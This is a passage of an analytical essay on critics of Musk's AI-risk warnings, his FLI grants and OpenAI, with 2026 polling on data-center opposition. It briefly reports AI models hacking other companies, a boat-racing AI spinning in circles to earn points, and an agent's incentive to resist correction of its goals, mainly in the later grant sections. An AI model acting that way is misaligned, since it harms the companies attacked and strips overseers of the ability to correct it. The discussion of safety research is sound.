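ITIF was wrong about the warnings' effect on funding. Russell and Tegmark wrote at the end of 2015 that AI had received more investment than ever during the two years in which the safety debate heated up. Their main example was OpenAI's $1 billion, which they called "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history". The example was weaker than they knew, because most of the money never arrived and some of what did came from Musk. His own donation doesn't show that his warnings failed to deter other investors.

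Later spending is much stronger evidence. According to the Atlantic Council, local opposition delayed or canceled 75 major data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. They were worth more than $130 billion, far more than that pledge. The comparison with a research laboratory is rough, because the money was for buildings and computers, some of which would have done work other than AI. Still, an industry planning that much construction is not short of investors.

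Investment might have grown even faster if Musk had kept quiet, and spending totals cannot rule that out. But the effect would have to be small compared with the growth that did occur. His fears may even have increased investment, since they helped bring about OpenAI, whose ChatGPT set off much of the commercial race.

ITIF was more accurate about public fear. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. The canceled data centers suggest that such feelings can now stop projects, as in Wisconsin, where residents' opposition ended plans for a $12 billion campus. Atkinson had predicted roughly this, though he was thinking of research budgets and legislators rather than local permits. An October 2026 post listed on ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page put canceled data-center investment for the year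 at $260 billion and warned that the cancellations could lead to the loss of more than two million jobs.

People have several reasons to oppose a data center, and fear of AI is only one. A survey of 2,007 adults in August 2026, which ITIF ran with the polling firm Public First, gives some idea of how much it matters. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), 46 percent opposed a new data center in their community and 26 percent supported one. The pollsters also asked about building more data centers in the country for particular purposes:

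| Purpose of the data center | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Naming AI as the purpose turned an 18-point lead for supporters into a 2-point deficit, even though the buildings would look much the same and use water and electricity in either case. Public First's head of research, Seb Wride, concluded that the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general".

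Much of that concern has little to do with extinction. Brookings connected the opposition to electricity bills, fears about jobs and a feeling that ordinary people have no control over the technology. The Daily Upside cited a Pew survey in which 71 percent of respondents were worried that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, the problem Ng had wanted people to worry about.

Musk was not the only person warning about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A year later Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI with a post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 had an audience many times larger. Fortune called the two posts nearly identical and attributed the difference to reach and a changed political climate. If similar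 warnings can have such different effects two years apart, public opinion matters at least as much as who gives the warning. Wride said that opposition to data centers had grown fast since the start of 2026, and Musk had given his speech to the governors nine years earlier.

Companies also drove the AI investment boom because deep learning kept producing better systems and customers paid for them. Musk's speeches did not create that demand and were unlikely to stop it.

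### ITIF and Zuckerberg since 2023

ITIF has become less certain about the future of AI but still opposes restrictions. In 2015 Atkinson wrote that it "should not be debatable" that fully autonomous AI was a long way off. Eight years later Omaar told the Senate forum that experts disagreed about AGI, that policymakers were "unable to know which group is right", and that they would therefore have to deal with the potential risks. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to develop tests for AGI, watch for signs that somebody had built it, and plan for that event. She still objected to apocalyptic religious language, which she thought hindered good-faith work on the risks.

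By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed stopping the technology through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Daniel Castro, who had succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would give China an advantage without removing the danger. He said in ITIF's statement (2026) that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". But he also wanted safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside development, and asked Congress to keep strengthening them. Most of the researchers who signed the 2015 open letter could have agreed with that request.

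Zuckerberg's position has shifted further. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that his company would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to use and modify. Fortune (2025) read this as a warning that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful for the company to share openly, as it usually had.

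Zuckerberg is still optimistic about AI. In 2026 Meta began an advertising campaign against gloomy views of it. One video included the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers," according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). That August he published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he was surprised that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom". He couldn't understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He had thought in 2017 that it was far too early to panic, but he now expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years, and he listed "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" among the problems his company was working on.

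Zuckerberg even proposed a form of government review. He wrote that leading laboratories should share unfinished versions of new models with the government during training, so that its engineers could find and fix security problems early. This is much weaker than the regulator Musk had wanted, because Zuckerberg intended it to work without slowing anyone down. But it would let officials see powerful AI before its release, and Musk's main demand in 2017 had been that they act before something went wrong.

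Zuckerberg's main safeguard is to give everyone a superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. This is a reasonable defense against people who would use AI to dominate others. It does much less about misaligned values, because it depends on each lawyer working faithfully for its client. If the systems share a flaw in their goals, distributing them widely will also spread that flaw.

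Anthony Aguirre, who now heads FLI, replied by asking what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control AI far more capable than existing models. AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Aguirre also called on governments to arrange a pause.

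## What critics said about the donations

Of the critics of Musk's warnings, only ITIF is known to have judged his spending, and it approved. When ITIF gave him a share of the Luddite Award, Atkinson called it an "obvious irony" that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on making AI safe. But he added that Musk's talk of summoning demons "takes us two steps back". Atkinson was probably right about safety research, which had very few large donors. He exaggerated about AI research in general, since Google had reportedly paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind alone.

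Ng, Brooks and Zuckerberg made no well-known comments on either gift, and their other opinions are a poor guide to what they would have said. FLI also funded research on how a self-driving car can detect situations it can't handle, and someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could still welcome that work.

### Motives and timing

Ng came closest to commenting on the donations in early 2017, but he was talking about Musk himself. He found it fascinating how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I.", and thought Musk correctly saw that AI would create "tremendous amounts of value". Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the remark from a Vanity Fair profile and shared its suspicion of Musk's motives, since Tesla's self-driving technology depended on machine learning. But she thought his motives hardly mattered,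 because he was getting people to think about the subject.

The suspicion doesn't fit the FLI gift very well. A review panel picked the projects and the grantees published their work, so Musk gained little that his competitors did not. It fits OpenAI better, if the company is right that within two years of its founding he wanted majority equity and the chief executive's job.

According to a viewer's summary of a recorded talk, Yann LeCun saw some risk from AI, but less than the public did. He reportedly agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but thought that for now people should talk about them without acting. It is unclear what he counted as acting. He had signed the 2015 open letter, which called for research, so he is unlikely to have meant that nobody should study safety.

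LeCun was more dismissive. He wrote on Facebook in February 2016 that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016), who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of FLI's grantees, made the same objection as Ng's critics on LessWrong, that the danger was not malevolence. He also quoted a more exact account from Stuart Russell. If a system optimizes an objective over *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible may break the speed limit and make the passenger sick. If people care about one of the neglected variables, they may hate the result even though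 the system did exactly what they asked.

LeCun's car comparison supports the grants more than it counts against them. Cars have brakes because engineers designed them, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI planned to use its grant partly to work on something similar for AI. Its researchers were building simple mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that lets its programmers fix errors in its goals. An ordinary goal-seeking agent has a reason to resist such corrections, because it will achieve less of its present goal if somebody gives it a different one.

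Another FLI project funded by Musk's donation addressed LeCun's question of when to act. Its researchers pointed out that distant problems can wait for more people to take them up, while work on near-term problems has to happen soon or not at all. They also thought direct work on safety would be worth more if human-level AI came early, and theory and training worth more if it came late. They planned to estimate the odds and recommend what donors like Musk should fund.

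### Brooks on alignment and proof

In his September 2017 essay, Brooks attributed the concern about misaligned values to researchers who had found "an intellectually interesting research problem" and used their prominence to promote it as urgent. He thought hangers-on had then presented it as a threat to mankind. This may describe some people's motives, but a problem can be both interesting and urgent, so Brooks needed other arguments to show that this one wasn't urgent.

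He objected more specifically to researchers who wanted to prove mathematically that an AI system's goals matched people's, which he called "a vain hope". Large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, he wrote, so nobody would prove very much about a large AI system. He added that people had lived alongside horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. That comparison is weak, though, because horses are stronger than their owners but cannot outwit them.

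Brooks was too pessimistic about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs had previously taken experts so long that they were impractical for most projects.

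The proofs covered 239 entry points at which testers feed data into the libraries. Testers normally try many inputs and wait for a crash. Claude instead proved that the compiled programs would always exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the guarantee covers inputs under 64 megabytes and applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

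None of this proves that an AI's goals are aligned with people's. A proof needs an exact statement of the thing to be proved. Engineers can write "this program never reads memory outside its limits" in formal logic, but nobody knows how to write "this system wants what people want" that way. FLI's 2015 call for proposals, quoted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). OpenAI's boat-racing system, which spun in circles because that earned points, could have passed a test of verification while failing one of validity.

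Proving alignment is also difficult because a modern AI model's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training, and hardly at all on the short program that runs the model. Engineers could prove that this program never crashes and still have no idea what goals training has given the model. So Brooks was wrong about the 1,000-line program, but his doubt about proving alignment has held up.

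Some of Musk's grantees shared that doubt. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA wrote in its proposal that the usual proof-based approach needed such unrealistic assumptions that it ended up "not proving much at all". One obstacle to that approach is purely logical. If an AI will rewrite itself only when it can prove that the new version will act safely, and the new version will also rely on proofs, then the old version has to trust those proofs. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent logical system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. The AI therefore can't prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy.

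IDSIA proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that proved useful in practice. Another team planned to build software for testing partial solutions to the logical problem. Many of the other projects did not depend on proofs, so Brooks's objection, even where it is right, applies to only part of the work Musk funded.

### Whether $10 million was too little

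Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* raised the simpler objection, in its title, that Musk was spending very little on AI if he believed his own warnings. The article put the grants at about $36,000 to $340,000. One of the smaller ones, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that compares the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and looks for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) explained that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

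Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap some of the work was. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

The gift was large for the field, though. According to GiveWell, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, two of the main organizations working on the problem, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. The $2 million a year Musk provided for the first round about equaled their combined budgets.

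FLI might also have struggled to spend much more at once. Open Philanthropy set its contribution after attending the panel's final meeting, and its $1.2 million was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. But applicants had to write long proposals for modest sums, and some strong ones from leading institutions had already withdrawn between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why, but it suspected that money was part of the reason and that this helped explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

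In hindsight, that was the program's most serious gap, because deep learning produced the systems that now worry people. Critics who said $10 million was too little were therefore partly right, since larger grants might have attracted more of the researchers who understood the technology best.

### What the grants paid for

Other critics thought the money would go to the wrong people. The day after Musk's pledge, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* reported that he had donated to help save the world, "or so he thinks", and that the money would go to "like-minded researchers". In 2016 a writer for the hardware site Hackaday mocked a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI. He wrote that he understood the desire to write about killer AIs, "especially when [Elon Musk] is sending you grant money".

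He gave no evidence that the money had influenced the paper, and FLI's list of projects doesn't look much like a reward for frightening people. It includes a study of who is legally liable when an autonomous system causes harm. It also includes a Musk-funded one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, whose organizers wanted to replace the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the media.

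Much of the technical work dealt with ordinary failures. Tom Dietterich's project was about what he called "unknown unknowns", the things a system's designers have not anticipated. AI systems of the time typically chose the action with the best expected result, based on the outcomes included in their models. Dietterich's team wanted a system to detect signs that its model of the world was incomplete. It would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the best of the rest, and request human help when necessary.

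Owain Evans, at Oxford, worked on inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Existing methods assumed that people act in their own best interest, so a machine watching a procrastinator would infer that he prefers to miss his deadlines. Evans wanted algorithms that allowed for impulsiveness and bad planning. Paul Christiano proposed that a system should make the decision its human operator would have made if consulted, which would avoid the need to ask a person about each one. He recognized that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might not understand the problem well enough to judge.

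Open Philanthropy reviewed the program after a year and a half. By then, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. These totals measure how much the grantees did but not how good the work was. Open Philanthropy singled out one workshop as useful for building the field. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's own advisers, ran that workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016.

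The grants may also have influenced public funding. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. But an official there had contacted him partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grants played any part.

Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy was less impressed with six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants went to people or groups who could fairly be called like-minded, since they were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.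 They would probably have done similar work anyway.

About a third of the projects looked clearly worthwhile to a sympathetic reviewer who was partly evaluating his own work and had not studied them in depth. Open Philanthropy did not name most of them, to protect reputations, so its judgments are hard for outsiders to check. That is a modest record, but Open Philanthropy had expected uncertainty. When it added its money in 2015, it wrote that the biggest risk was that the research might not turn out to be useful. It hoped mainly to bring academics into a new field, and it did not want good applicants to be discouraged.

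It had also considered a version of ITIF's worry, that attention to AI safety could lead to harmful regulation, but expected the grants to make such regulation less likely on balance.

The review did find a problem with incentives, but a different one from Hackaday's. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get funding, and then carry on as before. A donor who wants respectable academics to enter a new field runs this risk.

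### The case against funding OpenAI

Some of the sharpest criticism of the OpenAI gift came from people who shared Musk's fears. At its launch, OpenAI promised to make its work freely available. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably safer than a few, and Altman argued that if someone malicious got hold of an AI, everyone else's AIs would contain it.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win a fair race because testing takes time, so the hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a big enough lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch on his AI.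 Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Alexander agreed, concluding that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". FLI, which was still distributing Musk's other gift, republished the essay on its website.

Alexander's argument depended on the assumptions that AI might leap from animal-level to superhuman intelligence very quickly and that it would be hard to control. He accepted that if progress was slow and control easy, openness would keep any one company from becoming too powerful, but he didn't think that benefit was worth the risk of extinction.

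Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the kinds of openness that Alexander had treated together. He thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals were probably good. Sharing code and scientific results would mostly do good in the short term, but could later narrow the gaps between competitors. A laboratory can spend six months on safety without losing the race if it has a two-year lead, but not if its lead is two weeks. FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness (Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*).

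Other critics thought OpenAI was promising too little. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence welcomed the launch but considered open algorithms only a first step without shared data (*OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*). The philosopher Patrick Lin questioned OpenAI's aim of a good outcome for all, asking "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (quoted in Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He added that things could go wrong even without a profit motive.

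OpenAI's leaders privately accepted much of Alexander's argument almost at once. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders in early January 2016 that if AI took off quickly and safe AI was harder to build, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He thought it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, though for now sharing everything was good for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." Willison (2024) reproduced Sutskever's passage after OpenAI released the emails.

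OpenAI became much less open, so the specific danger Alexander described mostly did not come from its publications. AI has improved over years rather than in a single leap, and several laboratories have stayed close to one another. This is closer to the slow case, in which he thought openness made the most sense.

Another objection has held up better. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI did harm simply by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind, because DeepMind would be more dangerous in a race than on its own. Musk himself described this competitive pressure to the governors in 2017, about a year and a half after he helped create OpenAI.

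Musk would argue that Google was already far ahead and that a rival committed to safety was better than none. OpenAI did fund important safety research. In 2017 Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind showed how to train a system by repeatedly asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. This work resembled his FLI project, and laboratories later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. It also made chatbots much more useful, which helped turn ChatGPT into a product and intensified the AI race.
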